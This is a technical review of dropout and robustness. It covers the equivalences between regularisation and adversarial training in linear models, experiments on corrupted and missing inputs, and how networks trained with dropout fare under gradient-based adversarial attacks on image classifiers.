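A linear support vector machine separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Its hinge loss for an example is max(1 − y(w·x + b), 0), which is zero only if the example lies on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin. Training usually adds a penalty on the size of w. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008), an adversary may move any of the training points, but the sizes of the moves may add up to at most c.

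If no straight boundary separates the training classes, the worst total hinge loss is exactly the ordinary total plus c‖w‖, where c is the limit on the total distance the training points can be moved. Moving a point by a distance t raises its loss by at most t‖w‖, so moving the points by a total of c raises the total loss by at most c‖w‖. Moving one misclassified point by the full distance c can achieve this increase, and there is always a misclassified point when the classes overlap. If a boundary does separate the classes, the formula is only an upper limit. The penalty uses the l2 norm of w if the moves have an l2 limit, and the sum of the absolute weights if they have an l-infinity limit.

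A shared budget is much tighter than the same limit applied to each image, which is the usual approach. With 1,000 training points and c = 1, the adversary can move the points by an average of only 0.001, whereas a limit of 1 on each point would allow a total movement of 1,000. Xu and colleagues regard a limit on each point as overly conservative because they wanted to explain generalisation. They treat the test examples as slightly displaced copies of the training examples, so their adversary represents sampling differences more than someone trying to fool the classifier. They use this idea to prove that the regularised classifier's performance converges to the best possible as data accumulate.

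#### Deleting the most useful features

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, considered an adversary who may set up to K inputs of each example to zero, choosing different ones for each example. They had in mind dead camera pixels, and spam whose authors stop using telltale words. The worst choice is easy to find. Input j contributes y w_j x_j towards the correct class, so the adversary deletes the K inputs with the largest contributions, and the hinge loss becomes

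max(1 − y(w·x) + s, 0),

where s is the sum of those K contributions. Globerson and Roweis showed that a standard type of optimisation problem, a quadratic program, finds the best weights. It needs roughly one variable for every input of every training example, so it was practical only for data sets with about a thousand examples and a thousand inputs.

Adversarial deletion is the worst-case counterpart of input dropout. Dropout deletes more inputs, about 157 of 784 pixels at p = 0.8, but it chooses them at random. In images of a 5, the adversary deleted the 50 pixels whose removal made the digit look most like a 3.

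In a simulation with 20 inputs, one far more informative than the rest, the error of an ordinary support vector machine rose as the informative input went missing more often, while the error of the robust classifier, trained with K = 1, stayed roughly constant. The robust classifier also lost less accuracy on MNIST digit pairs when up to 150 pixels were missing. The pixels were deleted at random, and K was chosen for each number of deletions using held-out images with the same damage. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing, the best K was 25, so preparing for fewer, worst-case deletions worked better than matching the number of random ones. The experiment supports using the method for broken sensors but did not test it against a real adversary.

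#### Multiplying inputs by random factors: dropout

Dropout has an adversary of its own. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, let the adversary multiply each input by a random factor ξ_j and choose the distribution of each factor, subject to these conditions:

- Every factor lies between 0 and 1/p.
- Every factor has an average of 1.
- The factors are independent of one another, of the inputs and of the correct answer.

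They proved that for linear regression, logistic regression and related models, dropout noise causes the highest expected loss of any distribution the adversary may choose, whatever the weights are. Training with dropout on the inputs therefore minimises the worst-case expected loss.

The proof works because the loss is a convex function of each factor, meaning that its graph curves upwards. Among distributions on an interval with a fixed average, the one that puts all its probability on the two endpoints gives a convex function its highest expected value. The endpoints here are 0 and 1/p, and an average of 1 requires a probability of p on the upper one, which is the dropout distribution. Replacing the factors one at a time with dropout factors therefore never lowers the expected loss. Suppose a single input contributes 1 to the score, the correct answer is 1 and p = 0.5. A factor spread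 evenly between 0 and 2 gives an expected squared error of 1/3, while a factor that is always 0 or 2 gives an error of 1.

A model's dropout loss on the training set is therefore at least as high as its expected loss on any data that permitted factors could produce from that set. Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that real new data generally do not arise this way, so the theorem alone does not guarantee generalisation. They also propose a dropout rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. It is meant to keep the training loss from being misleadingly low by making it exceed the true loss with a chosen probability. With 10 inputs, 1,000 examples and a target of 95%, the training loss exceeded the true loss in 94% of simulated runs. This compares with 40% for ordinary least squares and 52% when the dropout rate was chosen by cross-validation, which tests candidate rates on held-out parts of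 the training data.

This adversary is much weaker than the word "robust" suggests. It cannot shift the average score, because every factor averages 1, and it cannot coordinate its changes across inputs or choose them based on the correct answer. With 784 inputs equal to 1, weights of size 0.01 and p = 0.5, it can give the score a standard deviation of at most 0.28.

The duplicated feature shows how the four adversaries differ. Here the feature and the correct answer are both 1, and the weights add up to 1:

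| Training method | What the adversary may do | Added loss, one copy | Added loss, spread over n copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | Shift every feature's column by up to c (l2) | c | c |
| Support vector machine | Shift training points by c in total (l2) | c | c/√n |
| Worst-case deletion | Delete one input per example | 1 | 1/n |
| Dropout regression | Multiply inputs by independent random factors | (1 − p)/p | (1 − p)/(pn) |

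### What changes in a deep network

These equivalences depend on the score being linear in the noise. Nonlinear layers break this linearity, as they do for weight scaling, so dropout on the inputs of a deep network no longer reduces to the ordinary loss plus a simple penalty on the weights. Blanchet and colleagues extended their theorem to the units that feed the output layer, whose activations act as the inputs of a linear model. They found no general solution for noise on the inputs of a network with one hidden layer, and offered only a rough argument that dropout is close to the worst case when the noise is small and the output is a linear regression.

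The redundancy that dropout encourages among hidden units may also fail to protect against changes to the input. Suppose n hidden units all compute the same function of the image, and the output layer averages them. Losing one unit changes the output by 1/n of its value. But a change to the pixels alters all n units together, so the output is as sensitive to the image as it would be with a single unit. Spreading weight over hidden units helps against changed pixels only if the units depend on different parts of the image.

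Dropout also has an effect beyond the penalty. In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) separated the change in the average objective from the effect of the randomness in each update, which is similar to the effect of training on small batches. They derived approximate formulas for both effects in deep networks, based on derivatives of the model and the loss, and found that these could replace dropout in practice.

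Recent theory has extended the exact results to some networks with more structure. Agrawal and colleagues showed that their penalty for transformers is the known penalty for a linear layer plus a term that depends on attention, which a transformer uses to weigh the parts of its input against each other. The exact equations of Mori and Mignacco are another example. Both results concern error on ordinary data, and neither bounds the damage a changed input can do.

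#### Ensemble robustness

Zahavy, Kang and colleagues (2016), in *Ensemble Robustness and Generalization of Stochastic Deep Learning Algorithms*, tried to connect robustness and generalisation in deep networks directly. Xu and Mannor had shown that a training method generalises well if its loss hardly changes between a training example and any similar example. Deep networks do not seem to fit this theory, because they generalise well despite failing on adversarial images. Zahavy and colleagues relaxed the requirement by averaging over the networks that a random training method might produce.

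The definition of ensemble robustness divides all possible examples into K regions. For each training example, an adversary finds the example in the same region whose loss differs most from the training example's loss, and may choose a different one for each network. The method is ensemble robust with a value of ε̄ if this largest difference, averaged over the random choices made in training, is at most ε̄ for every training example. Some networks may be fragile on some examples, as long as most are not.

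For dropout, they derived a limit on how far the loss on new data can exceed the training loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

ε̄ + D + √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ))/N),

where N is the number of training examples and the loss lies between 0 and 1. The term D shrinks as the network gets deeper, provided that changing the random masks of any one layer barely changes the loss.

The limit is too loose to be useful for images. With 60,000 training examples, the last term falls below 0.1 only if there are fewer than about 430 regions. Each region would then contain very different images, so ε̄ would probably be large. Making ε̄ small would take far more regions. Zahavy and colleagues say they did not aim for tight guarantees.

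The theorem also takes ε̄ as given, so it implies that a dropout network generalises well if its ε̄ is small, but not that dropout makes ε̄ small. The experiments did not test whether it does, because none of them used dropout. The networks were trained on MNIST and on images of printed letters, using either ordinary training or a method that learns a probability distribution over the weights, each with and without adversarial training. On MNIST, generalisation had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.90 with robustness averaged over five networks, depending on the method, and of 0.64 to 0.85 with the robustness of a single network. Networks that were less sensitive to small worst-case changes around their training images therefore tended to do better on new images, but this correlation does not show that one causes the other.

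## Noisy, corrupted and missing inputs

Globerson and Roweis studied missing pixels in a linear classifier, but in practice photographs can also be grainy or blurred, sensors can fail, and data feeds can arrive late. One hypothesis is that dropout protects a network only against damage that resembles the noise used in training.

On this hypothesis, the effect of dropout depends on which units it drops. Dropout on the inputs trains the network on incomplete examples, so it should help when inputs are missing. Dropout on hidden units leaves every example intact and removes features inside the network, which real damage to an input rarely does. Blurring a picture, for example, changes many hidden units in a coordinated way, while dropout switches off each unit independently.

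The size of each dropped piece should matter too. If 20% of an image's pixels go missing at random, most of each missing pixel's neighbours remain and carry nearly the same information. Dropping a whole sensor removes all of its readings, as a real fault does.

### Corruption benchmarks

The 15 types of damage in ImageNet-C, the benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich, fall into four families:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
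- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changed brightness.
- **Digital:** changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of damage at five severities each, giving 75 damaged versions of every test photograph. CIFAR-10-C applies the same types of damage to the small CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks are supposed to train without these corruptions, so the benchmarks measure how well a network copes with unfamiliar damage. They are therefore a hard test for any method that helps only when the test damage resembles the perturbations used in training.

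Neither benchmark tests missing inputs. Laugros and colleagues point out that ImageNet-C does not hide parts of images, or shift or rotate them.

Robustness scores also depend on choices unrelated to dropout, such as the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares optimisers and reports the best overall accuracy on ImageNet-C for networks trained with Muon. A fair test of dropout therefore has to hold everything else fixed.

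### Monte Carlo dropout on noisy photographs

Sarhangzadeh and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10-C, using only Gaussian noise at severities 1, 3 and 5. They trained the network with a dropout rate of 0.2 and averaged five passes. They compared it with an ensemble of five independent networks and three other methods. In their own method, stochastic activations, each unit switches at random between the rectified linear function and a smoother one. This method also averages five passes but drops no units. Test-time augmentation averages one network's predictions over five randomly cropped or flipped copies of the image. The Laplace approximation replaces a trained network's last-layer weights with a probability distribution centred on their trained values.

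The table gives accuracy, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy in brackets. A network with a gap of zero is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.

| Method | No noise | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.54% (0.011) | 82.95% (0.015) | 43.89% (0.184) | 17.22% (0.263) |
| Independent ensemble | 94.94% (0.009) | 84.96% (0.042) | 43.03% (0.276) | 15.87% (0.266) |
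| Stochastic activations | 94.59% (0.009) | 83.96% (0.040) | 43.11% (0.202) | 16.98% (0.162) |
| Test-time augmentation | 94.23% (0.011) | 29.20% (0.401) | 12.08% (0.429) | 11.51% (0.353) |
| Laplace approximation | 93.83% (0.090) | 28.29% (0.213) | 12.39% (0.222) | 11.44% (0.288) |

Dropout was the least accurate method on clean images and the most accurate at severities 3 and 5. Its confidence was the most reliable at severities 1 and 3. Sarhangzadeh's group suggests that removing features acts as a strong regulariser against noise.

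The evidence that dropout helped is thin. Dropout leads the next best method by 0.8 points at severity 3 and 0.2 at severity 5, and every method except the ensemble was trained only once. At severity 5, every method is close to the 10% accuracy of guessing. The comparison also omits the same network without dropout, so it can't isolate dropout's effect.

The two weakest rows, test-time augmentation and the Laplace approximation, also look odd. Both methods start from a network trained in the ordinary way, as does each member of the ensemble, so it is hard to see why one such network would score below 30% at severity 1 when five together score 85%. The figures may reflect a problem with how the group ran those two methods.

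*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019), the best-known earlier comparison, tested several ways of estimating uncertainty on images, text and other data as the test data moved further from the training data. Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates fell steadily for every method, and methods that were well calibrated on ordinary test data were usually not well calibrated on shifted data. Independent ensembles did best on most measures and held up better as the shift grew, but still left a lot of room for improvement. Dropout in the last layer alone gave less uncertainty on shifted and unfamiliar data than dropout throughout the network, so its uncertainty estimates were less likely to reveal a problem.

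The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Ovadia and colleagues tested many kinds of shift, while the 2026 study tested only random noise, the corruption on the benchmark that most resembles dropout.

### Dropping whole side variables

Training noise matches real faults more closely in forecasting. A model that predicts tomorrow's electricity prices may use past prices together with exogenous variables, such as demand forecasts. These variables come from other systems and may be wrong, late or absent.

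At each training step, *Exogenous Dropout* (Hu and Ai, 2026) sets each side variable to zero with 30% probability over its entire time span, past and future. As in ordinary dropout, it multiplies the remaining variables by 1/0.7.

They tried this on five forecasting models and three kinds of data: electricity prices in five markets, the water level of a Chilean reservoir, and weather measurements with 20 side variables. Each model looked back 168 time steps and predicted the next 24. At test time they damaged the side variables in one of three ways:

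- **Noise:** they added random numbers with the same standard deviation as the variable itself.
- **Misalignment:** they shifted the side variables by 3 to 24 time steps.
- **Missing variables:** they set all the side variables to zero.

Every result was compared with the error of a baseline model that uses only past values of the quantity being predicted. A model that does worse than this baseline would be more accurate without its side variables. The table shows the percentage difference in squared error between an existing model, DAG, and the baseline on electricity prices. Negative numbers mean that DAG had the lower error.

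| Dropout rate | Undamaged | Noise | Misalignment | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −27.5 | +32.2 | +24.8 | +23.7 |
| 0.1 | −27.5 | +17.3 | +7.3 | +8.6 |
| 0.3 | −26.1 | +3.4 | −7.9 | −4.3 |
| 0.5 | −24.2 | −2.8 | −12.6 | −8.8 |
| 0.7 | −21.9 | −6.2 | −13.9 | −10.4 |

Without dropout, forecasts made with damaged side variables were much worse than forecasts made without any. At a dropout rate of 0.5 or more, the model beat the baseline under all three kinds of damage and lost only a few points of accuracy on undamaged data.

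The gains under noise and misalignment count against a strict version of the matching hypothesis, because training only removed variables. A likely reason for the gains is that dropout made the model depend less on its side variables in general. In a linear model, the dropout penalty would apply only to the side variables' weights, shifting weight towards the past values of the target. Hu and Ai never damaged those past values. Relying on them protects well against any fault in the side variables, but would not help if the target's own history were wrong.

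Across the five models, three kinds of data and three kinds of damage, a dropout rate of 0.3 reduced the error in 39 of 45 cases. It increased the error in the other six, four of which involved misalignment, the kind of damage least like a missing variable. On the weather data, DAG's advantage over the baseline under misalignment shrank from 19.3% without dropout to 5.1% at a rate of 0.7. Two of the five models also trained unreliably on some data, so their figures are weak evidence about dropout.

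Hu and Ai attribute the good results with missing variables to dropout, which exposes models to this situation during training. That holds for the reservoir, whose two side variables, precipitation and inflow, are both dropped in 9% of training steps. With 20 weather variables, the chance of dropping them all is 0.3^20, or about 1 in 29 billion, so the model in effect never trained with all of them missing. Dropout still cut one model's error in the weather test from 38.8% above the baseline to 3.5% below it, so training with some variables missing seems to have been enough.

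That model was BoundEx, which Hu and Ai had built to test whether robustness needs a special design. It has a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much the side variables influence the forecast. When the gate is closed, the model uses only the target's history. The gate did not close when the side variables failed. On electricity prices, its average value was 0.73 with undamaged variables and 0.60 with all of them missing. The design helped on the reservoir and weather data, but DAG with dropout had lower errors on all three kinds of data. BoundEx was also more sensitive to the dropout rate. At a rate of 0.7, its error on undamaged electricity data rose to 11.7% above the baseline.

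### Failed sensors and weak signals

Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, studied detectors that decide whether a short recording contains an event, such as a small earthquake. In the field, these detectors must cope with failed sensors and signals that are weak compared with the background noise. The data came from Japanese seismometers, an optical fibre in a geothermal well in Utah, and vibration sensors on machinery. Every recording had eight channels of 256 samples.

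Kurosawa tested sensor dropout on CEPHALON, a deliberately redundant network with eight parallel branches and three output heads. During training, sensor dropout set each channel to zero with probability 0.2 but always kept at least one channel. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, which measure how often a detector ranks a recording with an event above one without, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. At −5 decibels the noise has about three times the power of the signal.

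| Test condition | With sensor dropout | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Four of eight sensors missing | 0.982 | 0.741 |
| Seven of eight sensors missing | 0.586 | 0.543 |
| Noise as strong as the signal (0 decibels) | 0.970 | 0.808 |
| Noise stronger than the signal (−5 decibels) | 0.899 | 0.603 |

The results for missing sensors fit the matching hypothesis. With a dropout rate of 0.2, at least four sensors are missing in about 5.6% of training examples, and exactly seven are missing in only about 1 in 12,000. The gain from sensor dropout is large with four sensors missing and small with seven. The tolerance of failed sensors came from the training and did not need CEPHALON's elaborate design, since ordinary networks trained with the same sensor dropout did just as well or better. A plain convolutional network scored 0.986 with four sensors missing and 0.744 with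 seven.

The results for noise do not fit the hypothesis, since no noise was added in training. A possible explanation is that sensor dropout spreads the detector's weight across channels, as it does when features vanish in a linear model. If all eight channels carried the same signal with independent noise, averaging them would cut the noise power to one eighth, a 9-decibel improvement over relying on a single channel.

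However, sensor dropout did not protect every network against noise. At −5 decibels, two networks trained with it scored close to chance, with 0.512 for the plain convolutional network and 0.502 for a similar network built for sequences. A small transformer scored 0.698. Kurosawa did not report results for these networks without sensor dropout, so the dropout may have helped them a little or not at all.

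Kurosawa switched off most of CEPHALON's redundancy at prediction time, leaving one branch and one head. The score at −5 decibels fell only from 0.899 to 0.853, whereas it was 0.603 without sensor dropout in training. Kurosawa concludes that training matters more than redundancy. That is right about CEPHALON, but the convolutional networks failed despite sensor dropout, so sensor dropout alone is not sufficient. CEPHALON also has a more complex shared first stage, which weights the channels differently for each recording. No experiment removed that stage, so it may be what allows sensor dropout to help against noise.

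### Matching hidden noise to the damage

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested the matching hypothesis directly for noise on hidden units. They did not use dropout, but one of their conditions resembles it. They worked with a small convolutional network that classifies pictures of clothing, and their method has four steps:

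1. Train the network normally.
2. Run clean and damaged copies of the training images through it, and record how the damage changes the activations in one hidden layer.
3. Measure the covariance of these changes, which describes how much each unit moves and which units move together.
4. Add random noise with the same covariance to that layer, freeze the weights up to that point, and retrain the later layers on clean images.

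They compared this with two other kinds of noise. One kept each unit's variance but was independent across units, and the other was independent with the same variance in every unit. All three had the same average variance per unit.

Under fairly strong motion blur, accuracy was 64% with the matched noise, 29% with either kind of independent noise, and 30% with no noise. Independent noise gave limited protection against Gaussian noise, impulse noise and snow, and little or none against other damage. Noise matched to one kind of damage also gave little or no protection against most others.

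These results suggest why hidden dropout might help on noisy photographs but not on blurred ones. Dropout noise is independent from unit to unit, like the noise that did not help against blur. The comparison is inexact because the size of dropout noise depends on how active each unit is.

Two results limit the hypothesis. No noise protected against elastic distortion, even when it matched the distortion. Against deliberate attacks, noise shaped by ordinary Gaussian damage protected the network about as well as noise shaped by the attacks. Stronger noise also lowered accuracy on clean images, and it could even lower accuracy on the type of damage it was matched to. Under moderate blur, accuracy was 70% at one noise strength and 64% at four times that strength.

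### Training on images that are mostly noise

Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, trained networks on images in which each pixel had some probability, called the corruption level here, of being replaced with a random value. Input dropout differs only in that it sets the pixel to zero and may rescale the others.

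Their networks had three hidden layers of 128 units and learned to classify handwritten digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. They tested on clean images first. Even when 80% of the pixels in every training image were random, which left the images barely recognisable to people, accuracy stayed at about 70% or more on all three data sets.

Random replacements cancel out when the network combines many examples. Suppose that a pixel is always 1 in pictures of a 7 and always 0 in other digits, and that 90% of pixels are replaced with random values. Its average value is then 0.55 among the 7s and 0.45 among the rest. The difference can't be seen in a single image, but with 6,000 images per class the random error in each average is only about 0.004.

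Tahmassebpur and colleagues proved that very wide networks end up using these averages when almost all of the input is noise. The network's score for class i is, apart from constants and random error, proportional to

(1 − c) Σ_k x_k (m_ik − m_k),

where c is the corruption level, x_k is pixel k of the test image, m_ik is the average of that pixel over the clean training images of class i, and m_k is its average over all classes. The network picks the class whose average image best matches the test image. The rule is the same for any depth and for many activation functions. In experiments, networks of finite width followed it closely above a corruption level of about 0.9 and began to depart from it below that.

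Heavy input noise therefore makes a deep network more robust by reducing it to a very simple classifier. The average image of a class is a useful template on these data sets, but would be a poor one for photographs in which the object can appear anywhere.

The group then corrupted the test images as well. For each level of test corruption, the best training level was close to the test level. Training on clean images worked best for clean test images but poorly for corrupted ones. These results are the clearest support for the matching hypothesis, although they come from small networks and one kind of corruption at a time.

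### From perturbed weights to perturbed inputs

How closely the training noise resembles the damage to test inputs matters, so training a network to tolerate changes to itself is not enough to make it tolerate changes to its input.

*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) studied how well networks tolerate noisy weights, which matters for low-power analogue chips that store weights imprecisely. The researchers added random numbers to the weights of an 18-layer network during training and at test time, and varied the noise strength at each stage. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, with the best training noise strength in brackets.

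| Noise strength at test | No training noise | Same strength in training | Best training strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.24% | 77.64% | 77.65% (0.05) |
| 0.03 | 71.95% | 75.82% | 76.26% (0.05) |
| 0.05 | 56.21% | 70.43% | 71.04% (0.06) |
| 0.07 | 47.09% | 59.39% | 61.36% (0.08) |

Training noise of the right kind helped a great deal, and it always worked best when it was somewhat stronger than the test noise. Matching the test strength gave the best results on the training images, but stronger noise did better on new images because it also reduced overfitting. The extra gain was at most two points, and the strongest training noise lowered accuracy without test noise from 79.3% to 77.1%.

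They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains against a weight change chosen to raise the loss. When the test noise was weak (strength 0.02), it beat training with random noise, 79.1% to 77.7%. At 0.05 it did worse, 66.5% to 71.0%, because the large worst-case changes left gradients too small for training to progress.

The main experiments did not damage any inputs, so they do not show that tolerance of noisy weights carries over. Simple algebra gives a reason for doubt. Let W be the weights of the first layer, x the input and ε a change to it. Then

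W(x + ε) = (W + Wεxᵀ/‖x‖²) x,

so any change to the input has the same effect as a certain change to the first layer's weights. A network that tolerated every weight change of that size would also tolerate the damaged input. Training with random weight noise covers only typical changes, however, and the change in the formula has a special form that depends on the image.

*Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (Glowacki, 2026) offers some evidence of a link between a network's sensitivity to changes in its weights and its sensitivity to noisy inputs. Two networks learned to tell apart two kinds of particle jet, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. One was trained normally, and the other was also penalised for changing its answer when a jet was viewed from a different moving frame of reference, which should barely affect the answer. They were about equally accurate, at 94.2% and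 94.0%. But the loss of the penalised network was much less sensitive to changes in its weights, with a maximum curvature only 8% as large. That network was also less sensitive to random errors in the particles' measured momentum.

This does not show that tolerance of weight changes caused tolerance of input changes. The penalty trained the second network on altered inputs, so it could have produced both kinds of tolerance. Glowacki also used only one network of each kind for the noise test, and trained neither with dropout.

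## Adversarial attacks on networks trained with dropout

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked networks that had been trained with dropout and, as is usual, made predictions with every unit present. The networks misclassified about nine in ten of the altered images. In later tests with stronger attacks, dropout alone gave little or no protection, although it sometimes helps when combined with adversarial training.

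### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose an attacker wants to raise a network's loss J on an image x with correct label y, and may change each pixel by at most ε. The fast gradient sign method finds a harmful change η in three steps:

1. Close to x, the loss is almost linear, so J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + Σ_k η_k g_k, where g_k is the rate at which the loss changes with pixel k. Backpropagation gives every g_k in one pass.
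2. Each pixel contributes separately to this sum. The best choice is therefore η_k = +ε where g_k is positive and −ε where it is negative.
3. The whole change is η = ε · sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y)), where θ stands for the weights and ∇_x J is the list of all the g_k. It raises the loss by about ε Σ_k |g_k|.

If the loss changes at rates of 0.8, −0.01 and −0.3 with respect to three pixels, and each pixel can change by at most 0.25, the attacker brightens the first pixel by 0.25 and darkens the other two by the same amount. This raises the loss by about 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.01 + 0.3) = 0.28. The second pixel changes as much as the first, although it affects the loss much less, because an l-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately.

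For logistic regression, the fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst-case change to an input when each pixel can change by at most ε. Goodfellow's group trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and the attack raised its error from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That limit is large, but people can still read the digits because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white.

### The 2014 results

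The main experiments used maxout networks, whose units compute several weighted sums and output the largest. Maxout's designers intended it for training with dropout. All figures below are for MNIST at ε = 0.25.

| Network | Error on attacked images |
|---|---|
| Maxout network | 89.4% |
| Trained with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel | 86.2% |
| Trained with random noise between −0.25 and 0.25 on each pixel | 90.4% |
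| Twelve networks averaged, attack on the whole ensemble | 91.1% |
| Twelve networks averaged, attack on one member | 87.9% |
| Adversarial training | 17.9% |

Random guessing among ten digits gives an error of 90%, so the first five rows are all within four percentage points of chance. The plain maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

The two rows with random noise show that training on noise as large as the attack does little to protect a network, as the linear model predicts. The twelve networks in the ensemble had different starting weights, dropout masks and orders of training examples. An attack computed on only one of them still fooled their average, so the other eleven must mostly have failed on the same images.

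Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that general methods of reducing overfitting, such as dropout, pretraining and averaging several models, do little to protect a network against attack. This conclusion goes somewhat further than their experiments, because they did not attack a matching network trained without dropout or vary the dropout rate. Most of their attacks on deep networks also used MNIST. The exceptions include a convolutional maxout network, which had an error of 87.15% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, and a demonstration in which the image classifier GoogLeNet misidentified an altered ImageNet photograph.

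The attack was also weak, but this strengthens the main finding, since a better attack could only have raised the errors. The size of the perturbation is a more serious limitation, because a small benefit from dropout would be invisible when every network is near 90% error.

### Stronger attacks

A single large step can overshoot. Suppose brightening one pixel by 0.1 raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.9, but brightening it by 0.3 lowers the loss to 0.2. If each pixel may change by at most 0.3, the fast gradient sign method jumps straight to 0.3 and makes the image easier to classify. An attack that takes steps of 0.05 and recalculates the gradient after each one would stop near the peak.

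Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trace how this idea developed. Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method in 2016, and in 2017 Madry and colleagues popularised projected gradient descent (PGD), which begins from a random point within the limit. Each step of PGD replaces the current change δ with

clip( δ + α · sign(∇_x J(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε ),

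where α is the step size and "clip" brings back any pixel that has moved beyond the limit. A common test on CIFAR-10 uses ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255.

The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change to an input, usually measured by its l2 norm, that causes a mistake. Many researchers now use AutoAttack, which *S2O* (2026) describes as a combination of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses AutoAttack together with 100-step versions of PGD and Carlini–Wagner.

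The choice of attack can change the measured accuracy considerably. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) measured one defended CIFAR-10 network at 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

### Networks with and without dropout

Later experiments made the comparison missing from the 2014 paper. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained the same networks with and without dropout, at a rate of 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for photographs of house numbers. Ke, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Group-Wise Dynamic Dropout Based on Latent Semantic Variations*, made the same comparison on pictures of clothing and CIFAR-100, and attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. The table gives accuracy under ten steps of PGD for networks without adversarial training.

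| Data set | Study | Largest change per pixel | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Yang and colleagues | 8/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| House numbers | Yang and colleagues | 8/255 | 2.66% | 1.52% |
| Clothing | Ke and colleagues | 8/255 | 8.98% | 2.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ke and colleagues | 2/255 | 7.53% | 9.25% |

Dropout made networks slightly more robust to adversarial attack on CIFAR-100, made no difference on CIFAR-10 and made them less robust on the other two data sets. On house numbers, it improved generalisation, raising accuracy on unperturbed images from 95.85% to 96.66%, but slightly reduced robustness to attack.

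Two other groups varied the dropout rate. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, trained a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network at several rates and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. None of the rates made it more robust than the plain network, whose accuracy fell from 89.8% to 56.4% when each pixel could change by two brightness levels out of 256. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, found no significant gain in robustness on MNIST under 40 steps of PGD at any rate they tried, whether they placed dropout only after the fully connected layers or after every layer.

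Ke's group reports a large benefit from a modified form of dropout, which groups the features in the network's last layers by similarity and drops features from crowded groups less often. On CIFAR-100, one version had 59.96% accuracy under the PGD attack in the table, compared with 7.53% without dropout.

This would be a remarkable gain from changing only the last layers, without adversarial training. The method may make the network more robust, or it may only make the gradients less useful to an attacker. Gradient-based attacks such as PGD cannot show which is the case, but black-box attacks or attacks that use a different loss could help. The group left the Carlini–Wagner attack to future work.

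All of these tests except some of Dhillon's turned dropout off for prediction. *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposes leaving it on, which is a different defence because the network under attack then changes randomly from one prediction to the next.

### Why the sub-networks fail together

Dropout's sub-networks share weights and receive the same altered image, so an attack usually affects them all in much the same way. Their average might resist an attack that defeats any one of them if different sub-networks failed on different altered images.

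A network with dropout on its last hidden layer illustrates this. The score is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. Dropout removes each unit in that layer with probability p = 0.5 and doubles the activations of the units it keeps.

1. The attacker's change to the image alters the activation of hidden unit i, which changes the score of the full network by c_i. The total change is C = Σ_i c_i.
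2. In a sub-network, the unit contributes 2c_i if it is present and 0 if it is not.
3. Over all masks, the change in the score therefore has a mean of C and a variance of Σ_i c_i².

Suppose an attack lowers the full network's score by 3 and 100 units contribute equally, 0.03 each. The standard deviation of the drop across sub-networks is then √100 × 0.03 = 0.3, so the score falls by 2.4 to 3.6 in about 95% of sub-networks. If the score was 1 before the attack, nearly all sub-networks now give the wrong answer. The spread would be wider if the effect depended on a few units, or if large contributions of opposite sign cancelled, but dropout training discourages both.

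Training also pushes the sub-networks towards the same answers, because the dropout loss penalises disagreement between them. Dhillon and colleagues suspect that this is why dropout gave little advantage in their experiments.

The twelve separately trained networks also failed together, so shared weights can't be the whole explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks trained on the same task learn similar functions, which resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same data. To test this, they gave images designed to fool a maxout network to two simpler models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. When the maxout network and the simpler model were both wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time and the radial basis function network 54.3% of the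 time. The agreement with the linear model supports their account, which still leaves some shared mistakes unexplained.

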